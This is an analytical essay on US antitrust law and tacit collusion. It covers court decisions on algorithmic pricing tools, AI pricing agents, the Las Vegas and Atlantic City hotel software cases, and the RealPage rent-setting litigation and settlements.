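
In the duopoly example, each seller earns 36 when both charge 6 and 32 when both charge 4, so each has a motive to conspire. Each also passes up the 40.5 it could earn this round by charging 4.5, which looks like action against its own interest. But both facts would be true even of sellers who had never communicated, because a seller that cares enough about later rounds loses by undercutting. The Third Circuit defines action against self-interest as conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and a price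 of 6 fits that definition with or without an agreement. Such action is stronger evidence of an agreement when it makes little sense even in a concentrated market. Hardiman's example is a firm that gives a competitor confidential price information and gets nothing in return.

That leaves evidence of a traditional conspiracy, meaning proof that the defendants "exchanged assurances of common action" or otherwise adopted a common plan. A plaintiff may prove this with circumstantial evidence, without showing any meeting or document. Valspar offered a trade association's statistics, but these covered production, stocks and sales volumes, not prices, and the association returned only anonymous totals. Valspar also pointed to the association's meetings, but no evidence showed that anyone discussed prices there.

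The emails were more suggestive. A DuPont employee proposed announcing a price rise as a test and wrote that if competitors did not follow, "we would also learn how well we've trained them". Hardiman read this as evidence against a conspiracy, since firms that had already agreed would not need public announcements to find out whether their rivals understood them. On that reasoning, a firm that deliberately teaches its rivals to follow its prices faces less legal risk than one that contacts them directly about prices.

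*Valspar* is an imperfect example because Valspar avoided about a third of the attempted increases, sometimes by playing one supplier off against another. A federal court in Maryland had also reached the opposite result on substantially the same record, refusing summary judgment in a class action by other buyers, and the remaining producers then settled. *Valspar* still establishes that, in the Third Circuit, economic evidence alone cannot prove a tacit agreement among the few sellers in a concentrated market.

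### Text messages at 20 cents

Between 2005 and late 2008, AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile each raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, usually from about 5 cents, while costs were falling. The plaintiffs' main evidence of an agreement was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest increase "colusive" [sic]. Judge Richard Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015) that the email was at least as consistent with lawful tacit collusion as with an agreement. The same executive had written earlier that the other carriers' increases did not mean T-Mobile had to follow, which suggests that T-Mobile had not promised to. Posner added that a firm may lawfully raise its price while counting on competitors to follow, as long as it does not communicate with them about it.

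Panner, who represented Verizon in the case, argues that the carriers were not colluding even tacitly, because each price increase would have been profitable whether or not the other carriers followed. Customers who still paid by the message sent so few that a few cents hardly mattered to them, and higher prices pushed heavier users toward monthly bundles, which the carriers preferred to sell. Some evidence supports this argument, since T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period and seems to have gained few customers by it.

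Panner contrasts *Text Messaging* with a 2002 case about high fructose corn syrup, a commodity whose sellers could raise prices only if their rivals did too. The Seventh Circuit, also in an opinion by Posner, overturned a summary judgment for the sellers in that case. If Panner is right, *Text Messaging* states the rule clearly but is a weak example of what the rule costs buyers, and *Valspar* is a better one.

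### Why the law leaves tacit collusion alone

The debate is over whether a court could do anything useful about tacit collusion. Nobody in it thinks tacit collusion is good for buyers, and Hardiman wrote that conscious parallelism harms consumers just as a monopoly does.

Donald Turner, the leading antitrust authority of the time, argued in 1962 that courts could not ban tacit collusion. A seller with few rivals cannot price rationally without considering how they will react, so a ban would require the seller to behave irrationally. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, raised the same objection in 1988, asking how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. According to Panner, Turner conceded that the words of Section 1 might cover such pricing but objected that courts had no remedy for it. Later courts also cite Turner for the separate claim that interdependent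 pricing is not an agreement.

In the duopoly example, such an order would require each seller to charge its best price for a single round, ignoring its rival's future reactions. The price would then fall to 4. To write that order, a judge would need to know the demand formula, which even the sellers may not know in a real market.

Posner replied to Turner in 1969, relying on work by the economist George Stigler that suggested a few rational sellers do not automatically arrive at the monopoly price. The duopoly example supports that premise, since charging 4 forever is as much an equilibrium as charging 6. If sellers bring about a high price, rather than having the market force it on them, a penalty might deter them. One can then describe a price rise as an offer and the rivals' decision to match it as an acceptance, which brings the conduct within the ordinary idea of an agreement. Posner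 also thought a remedy would be easier to find than Turner had believed.

Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School took up the argument in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) and credited Posner's article. Kaplow thinks the law should respond to the economic effects of conduct. Buyers in the duopoly example lose 28 a round whether the sellers met or only watched each other's prices, so he considers it formalistic to make the rule depend on how the sellers communicated. Posner reviewed the book and changed his mind after more than forty years, concluding that Turner had been right. In his *Text Messaging* opinion, Posner described Kaplow's position as "not the law, and probably shouldn't be".

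Posner gave practical reasons for not making tacit collusion illegal. A seller has to charge something, and if the price that maximises joint profit were illegal, the seller might have to prove that its price covered only its costs and a reasonable return. Antitrust law would then resemble the price regulation of public utilities, which had largely disappeared by the time Posner wrote. A new entrant that charged the going price would become a tacit colluder, so the rule might discourage the entry that brings prices down. Firms might also have to try to win one another's most loyal customers to show they were competing hard enough.

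These objections have merit as criticisms of the remedy, but they do not address Kaplow's claim that the harm is the same. With fines, a judge would not have to name a lawful price, but a seller would still need to know which price would avoid liability.

Pricing agents weaken Turner's premise that a seller cannot ignore how rivals will react. A manager cannot forget those reactions, but an owner can set an agent to maximise profit one round at a time, and in the duopoly example two such agents go to 4. A court could in principle order that setting without knowing the demand formula, but the owner would then have to use an agent that serves it less well. Legislators, more than courts applying Section 1, should decide whether the law should require that.

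### Two independent agents

In the hard case, two sellers independently run pricing agents. Each seller has told its agent to maximise long-run profit, and the agents see only posted prices. Suppose the price settles at 6.

According to *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age*, a December 2025 review by the law firm Goodwin, no case had yet tested decisions made by AI agents. The closest judicial remark since then came in the Third Circuit's casino hotel decision of July 2026, which contrasted the shared tool in that case with programs that firms use "separately and independently" to compete. The court was answering a hypothetical about spreadsheets and forecasting software, so the remark is a hint rather than a ruling. Under settled law, parallel pricing alone does not violate Section 1, even when sellers do it knowingly. How the rest of the test applies to AI agents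 is inferred from cases about people.

Both owners wanted profit and said so in their instructions, so motive is easy to show. But it is weak evidence of an agreement, because nearly every business wants profit.

The significance of action against self-interest depends on why the agents hold the price at 6. If each would punish a cut, this factor again shows only interdependence. If neither ever learned that undercutting is profitable, each owner is giving up profit, 4.5 in the first round alone. A court would be wrong to treat that loss as a sign of agreement, because it comes from a training failure.

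The choice of instructions might be better evidence, because a person makes it. In one of the experiments by Fish and colleagues, an agent that was reminded that lower prices increase sales volume earned more than a rival that was not. An owner who knew this and still left out the reminder would be giving up profit unless they expected the other owner to leave it out too. A plaintiff could argue that this expectation needs explaining. The defence would answer that owners are interdependent in choosing instructions just as they are in setting prices, and under *Valspar* that answer would probably succeed.

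By assumption, there is no evidence of a traditional conspiracy. Even Souter's example of simultaneous changes in pricing structure would be harder to use as evidence of an agreement, because an agent that checks rivals' prices every minute can copy a new structure almost at once. This gives the court an innocent explanation for the timing.

Better agents may also weaken the inference from price to agreement. Panner notes that the value of circumstantial evidence depends partly on how hard it is to keep prices high without an express understanding. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court assumed that it was hard, because firms had to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". The Third Circuit now thinks that AI can overcome this difficulty, and treated that as a reason to take the claim against the casino hotels seriously. For independent agents the same point helps the defendants, because the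 more easily two agents can hold a price of 6 without a promise, the weaker that price is as evidence of one. A complaint alleging only these facts would very probably fail under *Twombly*.

### Signals, knowledge and disclosure

Under the existing cases, a price an agent posts, and at which customers can buy, almost certainly does not count as communication with competitors. In *Valspar*, the court went further and refused to infer a conspiracy from announcements of future price increases. Hardiman cited decisions from two other appeals courts that had refused to infer a conspiracy from signalling without evidence of a prior agreement.

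Hardiman left open the possibility of a tacit agreement when one company proposes a price rise and the other says nothing but follows once the first raises its price. If one agent sent another a message proposing a price of 6, the exchange would look much like that example, although a court would still have to decide whether to attribute the message to the agent's owner.

Some price signals are harder to classify. An agent might post a price of 9 for two seconds in the middle of the night, when nobody is buying, and return to 6 once its rival does the same. Such a price has no commercial purpose, so a plaintiff could argue that it is a message. No decision discussed here settles this question. Learning agents routinely try odd prices, so the plaintiff would have to explain why this one was a proposal rather than an experiment.

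An owner may also know, perhaps from published experiments, that its agent tends to settle on high prices. That knowledge alone probably does not amount to a conscious commitment to a common scheme. DuPont's staff knew that their rivals tended to follow, hoped that they would and planned around it, and the Third Circuit still found no agreement. A scheme must also be common to both firms, and one owner's knowledge of its own software is not evidence of the other owner's commitment. The legal risk is greater when the owners know about each other's agents. The casino hotel plaintiffs alleged that each hotel knew its competitors were feeding data to the same tool and relying on its recommendations. But they also alleged that the hotels exchanged non-public data through that tool, which independent agents that see only posted prices do not do.

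If the owners tell each other which agents they use, the evidence of an agreement may become stronger, because rivals are now communicating about how they set prices. Much would depend on what they disclose and to whom. A press release naming a software supplier would probably add little to that evidence, because customers and investors are an obvious audience for it. Even direct exchanges of price information between competitors' sales staff did not prove a conspiracy in an earlier Third Circuit case about baby food, where nothing showed that the exchanges affected final prices.

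A private message is riskier. Suppose one seller tells the other that its agent charges 6 and drops to 4 after any cut. The rival now knows what undercutting would cost, and the sender has disclosed commercially sensitive information and would struggle to give a legitimate reason for doing so. This is close to the kind of act against self-interest that the court in *Valspar* recognised as meaningful. If the rival replies that it has set up its agent in the same way, the two owners have exchanged assurances about future prices. A court could find an agreement in that exchange under existing law, even if software chose every price afterwards.

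## When does sharing one pricing tool become a price-fixing conspiracy?

Two owners who never contact each other may still reach an understanding through a supplier they both use. American courts call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is an agent, supplier or buyer that deals with all the competitors, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim.

In the duopoly example, suppose both sellers license the same tool and it recommends a price of 6 to each. If the sellers have also agreed with each other to follow the tool, they have fixed a price, and a court will condemn the agreement per se. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each seller. Buyers can challenge those contracts only under the rule of reason, and only if the contracts restrain competition.

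Each seller could still earn more in the short run by undercutting the recommended price. To find an agreement among the sellers (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy), a court must conclude that a seller keeps to that price because its rival has in some way committed to following the same advice. Keeping to it only for fear of a price war is ordinary conscious parallelism, which is not enough.

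### Where courts have found the rim

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that when they supplied films to cinemas after the first run, they require those cinemas to charge at least 25 cents in the evening and give up double features. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the others, but all eight stood to gain if they all complied, and they largely did. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had agreed with each other, although no witness had described such an agreement. The Court said it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

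The evidence in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) was more direct. The retailer, worried about warehouse clubs such as Costco, persuaded leading toy makers to stop selling the clubs the same products it stocked. The toy makers did not want to leave a growing outlet to their competitors, and some would give it up only if the others did too. Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had joined a boycott.

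Apple played a similar role before it opened its e-book shop in 2010. Five of the six largest American publishers wanted to end Amazon's price of $9.99 for many new titles. Apple offered each a contract that let the publisher set the retail price but required it to match in Apple's shop any lower price elsewhere. A publisher would benefit from the contract only if Amazon also gave up control of its prices, and no publisher acting alone could force Amazon to do that. Apple kept the publishers informed about who else was signing, and in *United States v. Apple* (2015) a divided Second Circuit held it liable for organising their conspiracy.

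*Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016) is the closest of these cases to algorithmic pricing. An Uber passenger sued the company's chief executive, alleging that drivers who would otherwise compete all charged the fare that Uber's algorithm set. The passenger argued that each driver accepted Uber's terms knowing that the other drivers accepted the same fares, and so could count on not being undercut. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss the complaint, even though it did not depend on drivers sharing any secrets. The dispute later went to arbitration, so no court decided whether the drivers had actually agreed.

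In all four cases, the competitors' decisions made sense mainly because each expected the others to do the same, and that expectation came from the hub. A hotel, by contrast, may find good pricing software worth licensing whatever other hotels do, so the licence alone is weak evidence of an agreement.

### Separate licences in Las Vegas

The first federal appeal about pricing software, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and their software supplier, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit decided it in August 2025 and issued a corrected opinion in September. Writing for the court, Bea (2025) accepted that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's price recommendations. But the guests who sued had abandoned their claim of such an agreement, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, after the trial judge dismissed it. On appeal,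 they argued only that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised room prices.

Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, received each hotel's detailed price and occupancy data and recommended room rates at least once a day. A hotel could have the recommended rates entered into its own system automatically. A connected tool collected competitors' public prices. The guests alleged that Cendyn boasted in its marketing that hotels accepted 90 per cent of the recommendations, but they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

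The court held that the licences did not restrain trade in hotel rooms because they left each hotel with both the incentive and the ability to compete. To illustrate the incentive, Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm that discovers that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino. Several hotels might buy the research and start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to win the others' customers. Hotels were also able to compete because, although they had to pay Cendyn, they could charge what they liked and use other software as well.

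The Las Vegas hotel guests relied on a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a criminal conviction over a price list that a car dealers' association had circulated, even though no dealer had to follow it. Judge Bea answered that those dealers had agreed with each other to use the list as a starting point, while the guests no longer alleged any agreement among the hotels. The freedom to ignore a recommendation would not protect competitors who had agreed to follow it.

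The guests also could not rely on the licences' combined effect, because Bea saw no basis in antitrust law for treating several licences as harmful "in the aggregate" if none harmed competition on its own. The court therefore did not go on to apply the rule of reason.

The market research comparison works for software that gives a hotel information about its customers, but less well for software that also responds to competitors. If a vendor programmed every copy to charge 6 and drop to 4 after any cut, a hotel that knew its competitor had the same software would have no reason to charge 4.5. *Gibson* doesn't help buyers in that situation, because Bea wrote that even if every hotel had known that its competitors used Cendyn's products, its decision to use them too would be only parallel conduct.

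The American Antitrust Institute supported a rehearing by the full Ninth Circuit (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The court refused on 11 December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The guests then asked the Supreme Court whether contracts between competitors and a common pricing vendor are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), but that does not mean it endorsed the Ninth Circuit's decision.

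### Pooled data in Atlantic City

Guests of six Atlantic City casino hotels sued over the same software, which they called Rainmaker after its developer, and they kept the hub-and-spoke claim. Unlike the Las Vegas guests, they alleged that each hotel continuously supplied its current prices and occupancy to the algorithm, which processed them along with the same kinds of confidential data from the hotel's competitors. They said the algorithm then produced an "optimal" rate for each hotel several times a day and uploaded it automatically.

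Both sides agreed that the hotels had the final say over their prices. But the guests alleged that Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its recommended rates. They said that only selected staff could override a rate, that staff were to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it happened. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time.

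A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the complaint in September 2024 because the alleged conspiracy "lacks a rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years, which made joint action seem unlikely. The Third Circuit answered that the relevant parallel conduct was the hotels' continuing use of the software and the movement of their prices, rather than when they signed up. It added that an algorithm may become a means of collusion only after more competitors begin to feed it data.

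The hotels' prices did move oddly. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy allegedly fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

The court gave special weight to gambling. A casino hotel may also earn money from a guest's gambling, so it has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut its rates when rooms are empty. The guests alleged that the Atlantic City hotels had done this for years before the alleged conspiracy. The scheme would work only if each hotel knew that the others would not cut their rates, which supported an inference of collusion, and the court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation".

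Suppose that in the duopoly example each unit sold also brings the seller 3 from gambling. The competitive price falls from 4 to 2, and the price a single owner would charge falls from 6 to 4.5. If both sellers charge 4.5, each earns 56.25, while a seller that undercuts earns about 63.3. The gain from undercutting is about 7, compared with 4.5 before. But if prices return to the competitive level, each seller earns 50 and so loses 6.25 a round, compared with 4 before. These two changes cancel out exactly, so the sellers can sustain the single owner's price by tacit collusion at the same discount factor as before, about 0.53.

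Gambling income thus makes a high room rate better evidence that the hotels were not competing, but not, in this example, better evidence that they had agreed. The business may also have been changing for other reasons. According to state reports cited by the court, gambling's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 per cent in 2017 to 55 per cent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 per cent. A 22 per cent rise in room revenue is too small to explain a shift that large.

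The shared data is stronger evidence. Exchanging information is not unlawful per se, but the Third Circuit treated it as a practice that can support an inference of price fixing, and said there is rarely a legitimate reason to share commercial secrets with competitors. Hardiman gave a similar example in *Valspar* of conduct that interdependence alone may not explain. Shared data could also help keep prices high, because a tool that receives everyone's occupancy data can distinguish a competitor's price cut from a quiet week. But this effect is not certain. A 2019 paper by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which the court also cited, found that better demand forecasts make a firm more tempted to undercut competitors when customers are willing to pay a high price.

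The guests also alleged something similar to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, although the Third Circuit did not cite that case. Cendyn allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted its software, they would gain access to one another's live data through the algorithm and get much higher prices than each could achieve independently. One of its executives had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and Cendyn allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. If the guests can prove that the hotels adopted or kept the software on this understanding, that evidence will come much closer to showing a rim than a set of matching licences does.

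### Do the two courts disagree?

The pleaded facts overlap more than the opposite results suggest.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed through the software |
| Competitors' confidential data used in recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, were to use it only in extreme circumstances, and were scored |
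| Period of adoption | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Complaint reinstated |

Alston & Bird (2026) sees a split between the courts in a "nearly identical" case, while Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) finds the two decisions largely reconcilable. The Atlantic City hotels had also used the phrase "nearly identical". In August 2025, they alerted the Third Circuit to the new ruling in *Gibson*, which favored them because the Las Vegas hotels had won (Law360, *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al*, 2023).

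Arnold & Porter has the better argument about what the courts decided. The Ninth Circuit ruled on licences without a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels, while the Third Circuit ruled on whether the guests had adequately alleged one. Judge Bea also wrote in a footnote that the Ninth Circuit's analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among its clients. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) describes the Atlantic City decision as the first by an appeals court to directly address what a hub-and-spoke complaint of this kind must contain. The acceptance rate cannot explain the different results, since both groups of guests relied on the same figure.

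The judges still read similar facts differently. Bea thought a hotel might follow most recommendations simply because it trusted them or found them convenient, while the Third Circuit thought that following 90 per cent of them supported an inference of agreement. The Las Vegas guests also complained that the hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and begun to maximise profit at higher rates. Bea replied that economists assume every firm maximises profit. In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit treated a similar change of strategy as evidence of collusion. The two passages do not contradict each other, because the Las Vegas guests had already dropped the claim that the hotels agreed when Bea considered the change. But judges who lean towards Bea's view will read the next complaint differently from those who lean towards the Third Circuit's.

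Judges can disagree even about whether a complaint alleges that data was pooled. In the Atlantic City case, the New Jersey trial judge found no allegation that Cendyn had "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' data, but the Third Circuit found several paragraphs in the same complaint that adequately alleged it. The Third Circuit also did not require the guests to explain how the algorithm combined the data, because they could not know that about proprietary software before discovery.

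Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts that a complaint can survive if competitors gave the vendor sensitive, non-public information that the algorithm pooled to make recommendations, and will probably fail if they did not. This test fits the rulings in the two casino cases well. It is less good at separating harmful tools from harmless ones, because identical copies of a program can keep prices high using public prices alone. An agreement among competitors can also rest on something other than pooled secrets. In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, the alleged agreement rested on a fare that every driver knew the others would charge.

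### Spreadsheets and a guy named Bob

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, warned the Third Circuit against treating common business tools as conspiracies. In its brief, the center asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, or retailers by buying the same pricing surveys. Manufacturers may also use the same forecasting software to decide how much to produce. If sharing a tool were enough to prove a conspiracy, a firm would have to check what its competitors used before buying one.

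The Third Circuit called the warning "well taken" but thought the examples left out most of what the guests had alleged. Unlike a spreadsheet used by petrol stations, Rainmaker allegedly collected each hotel's confidential information and used it to produce prices for the others. It allegedly did this for most of the market, while each hotel was confident that the others would not undercut those prices.

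The court explained why software should make no difference with a comparison from a 2017 speech by Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC. If "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The International Center for Law & Economics had quoted another remark from the same speech in its brief in the Las Vegas case, that there is nothing inherently wrong with using computers to do business more effectively.

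These positions are compatible because Bob, unlike a spreadsheet, receives everyone's secrets and deals with all the competitors at once. But the comparison leaves out a step between Bob's role and a conspiracy among his clients. A client might tell Bob its plans, listen to his advice and then undercut everybody. The advice becomes price fixing when the clients share an understanding that they will follow it, which is why the acceptance rate, the limits on overrides and the hotels' knowledge of one another's participation matter so much.

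None of this has been through a trial, and the Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how Cendyn's software works. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (1 September 2026) reports that the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. The guests must now support their allegations with evidence, and the hotels may be able to show that Rainmaker kept each client's data separate.

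In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court for review. The Court might grant it because the two cases involve the same vendor, product and industry, and the Justice Department has supported plaintiffs in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But the claims differed on appeal, the facts are undeveloped, and the conflict between the decisions is weak, so the Court might wait for more appeals courts to rule, as it often does.

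### A language model as the hub

Competitors can also share a tool that wasn't designed for their industry. For example, two hotels might each ask the same general-purpose language model what to charge. In May 2026, Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, explained in *Old Crime, New Code* how this could become a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

In Glad's example, two competitors adopt the same model, give it non-public data about their prices, capacity or supply, and follow its price recommendations. Glad observed that most AI providers, according to their published terms, train their models on users' inputs by default. If those inputs include confidential business data, one firm's secrets may affect the model's later recommendations to the other. If the firms know this and rely on the model anyway, the model could serve as the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy.

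Glad called the rim "the hinge" of these cases and said it depends on what the competitors understand. If they know that their sensitive data will be used to set each other's prices, and take part on that basis, the per se rule and criminal charges become possible. Glad also said that the speech did not preview a charging theory or state new law. The speech predates the Third Circuit's ruling and cites the Atlantic City case as one that the trial court had dismissed for lack of a rim. The reversal supports Glad's theory because the Third Circuit relied on very similar allegations about what each hotel knew.

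A prosecutor would nevertheless have a harder case to make than the Atlantic City guests had. Rainmaker allegedly used live data, so it could respond to current vacancies. A language model learns from its users' inputs only when its developer retrains it, by which time the prices may be months old and mixed with vast amounts of unrelated text. Old data is much less useful for making sure competitors keep to a price, and Glad described the settlement in the *RealPage* rental case as allowing the vendor to use rental data that is at least a year old. The theory would not cover a firm whose contract forbids the developer to train on its inputs.

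The knowledge required is also more specific than Glad's account of the terms of service suggests. A hotel that reads those terms knows that the model may learn from users in general, but not that the hotel across the road uses the same model, supplies its occupancy figures or follows the advice. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* could read their competitors' names at the top of the letter, and the Atlantic City hotels allegedly knew who else was using Rainmaker. Without such knowledge, a hotel that receives a recommendation of 6 has no particular reason to think its competitor will not charge 4.5.

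The theory fits a specialised product better. Suppose a vendor builds a hotel pricing service on a language model, sells it to most of the hotels in a town and regularly retrains it on their results. In Cao and Hu's analysis, such retraining can push a shared model toward high prices when its recommendations match closely enough. Even if the model never revealed one hotel's figures to another, each hotel's confidential results would still affect the advice the others receive. If the vendor advertised this to all of them, the hotels would be in much the same position as the alleged users of Rainmaker.

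Now suppose the vendor keeps each client's data separate and never retrains the model on it. Two hotels may still receive matching recommendations because they use the same model with similar instructions. Prices could end up high, as they did for the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, but under *Gibson* the hotels would only have bought the same service independently. The Third Circuit's reasoning would not help buyers suing the hotels either, since it distinguished Rainmaker from tools that firms use separately. The buyers would need other evidence of a rim, such as a message in which one hotel told the other that it would follow the model if the other did.

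A contract that gives the vendor control over prices might create a separate legal risk. Hotels could refuse the recommendations Cendyn's software made, whereas an autonomous agent sets the price itself. Judge Bea noted that *Gibson* did not present the question of whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives a third party binding power over its prices. If a later court decides that it does, buyers could challenge the contract under the rule of reason without proving that competing sellers agreed with each other, though they would still have to show that the contract harmed competition. This theory would not apply to a seller that runs its own agent, because that seller has not given anyone else control of its prices.

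## What have the rental-software cases decided?

The hotel appeals concerned only the complaints, so neither court examined how the software worked. Renters and governments have brought similar claims over software that landlords use to set rents, and these cases have gone further, though none has reached trial. They have led to settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a court order that regulates one pricing program in detail, and a ruling based on another program's source code.

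### How RealPage's software allegedly set rents

RealPage is the largest commercial supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings in the United States. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a proposed settlement to the public, describes three of its products: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage denies wrongdoing, and no court has found the description correct.

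According to the department, AIRM and YieldStar used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. The products took these records automatically from the software landlords already used to collect rent and manage leases. LRO relied on figures that each landlord typed in, which sometimes also included confidential data.

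RealPage used landlords' records in AIRM at two stages. It first trained three models on them. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. When a landlord ran AIRM, the software combined these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at that building, then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar units) and a price for each unit. At this second stage, which the settlement calls runtime operation, the software also used competitors' confidential data.

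Fixed rules called guardrails could override the models. One raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. The software also used competitors' data to calculate a range of market rents. The complaint alleges that the software would not recommend a rent below that range but could recommend one above it. The department calls these limits a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling".

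A hard floor can keep prices high even when the software has no strategy. Suppose in the duopoly example that each seller's tool calculates the best price for a single round but may not recommend less than the other seller's current price. Once both sellers charge 6, each tool calculates 4.5 but has to recommend 6. The result is the same whether the rival's price comes from a confidential record or from the rival's website.

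Landlords could reject RealPage's recommended rents. But the company used several strategies to get landlords to accept them automatically, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). An "auto accept" feature put a recommended rent into effect without anyone approving it, if it was within set limits. RealPage also employed pricing advisors, who helped landlords with rents and software settings. According to the complaint, competing landlords also discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, and they and RealPage knew the software would align their rents.

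### The renters' case in Tennessee

In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in Nashville, took charge of the combined cases. The Justice Department supported the renters in November 2023, arguing that they had adequately alleged violations of Section 1. Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw refused to dismiss the main complaint in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), dated 28 December.

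Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage's Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit* reports that Crenshaw based the ruling above all on the undisputed fact that each landlord had given RealPage its own commercial data, knowing that RealPage required the same from the landlord's competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. This knowledge supplied the rim, meaning the agreement among the landlords, because a landlord that gives a vendor confidential data for its competitors' benefit has to expect something in return.

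The renters had plausibly alleged an agreement among competitors about pricing, but Crenshaw declined to apply the per se rule, partly because they had not alleged that landlords left their pricing entirely to RealPage. The renters would therefore have had to prove harm to competition in particular rental markets.

The landlords settled before anyone had to prove any of this. In the largest group of deals, 11 owners agreed in May 2026 to pay more than $218 million. The largest shares were $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million each from Camden and Mid-America, according to Bloomberg Law's *Camden Property Trust, Others Ink $218 Million Price-Fixing Deal* (2026). All the settlements total $359,925,000 and have the court's final approval, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

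The class covers people who paid rent between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 at properties licensed to use one of the three products. The settling defendants deny all wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who is right. The size of the fund is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. A company that loses a private antitrust case owes three times the damage it caused, plus the other side's legal fees, so a defendant may pay a large sum to avoid even a modest risk of losing.

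### The government cases

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in North Carolina in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They claimed under Section 1 that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and, separately, that landlords had agreed to align their pricing by using its software. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, which Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids.

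The claim about aligned pricing matters more for pricing agents. In a filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) argued that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their rents by adopting and using its products, because they understood that doing so would probably align rents. On that theory, each landlord's contract with RealPage is the unlawful agreement, and the department does not need to prove a rim of agreement among the landlords. The theory resembles the one the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Gibson*, the Las Vegas hotel case, except that RealPage allegedly trained and ran its products on the landlords' confidential data. The department has not had to prove the theory against any landlord that settled.

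Five of the six landlords have settled with the department. Cortland settled first, in January 2025, and its decree lets it use outside pricing software only with a compliance monitor (Federal Register, 2025). Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, reached a deal in August 2025. Judge William Osteen approved it, according to Courthouse News, and the judgment is dated March 2026. LivCor, owned by Blackstone, settled in December 2025, Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September 2026. Camden had not settled with the department when Pinnacle did, according to Multifamily Dive, although it had agreed to pay the renters in Tennessee.

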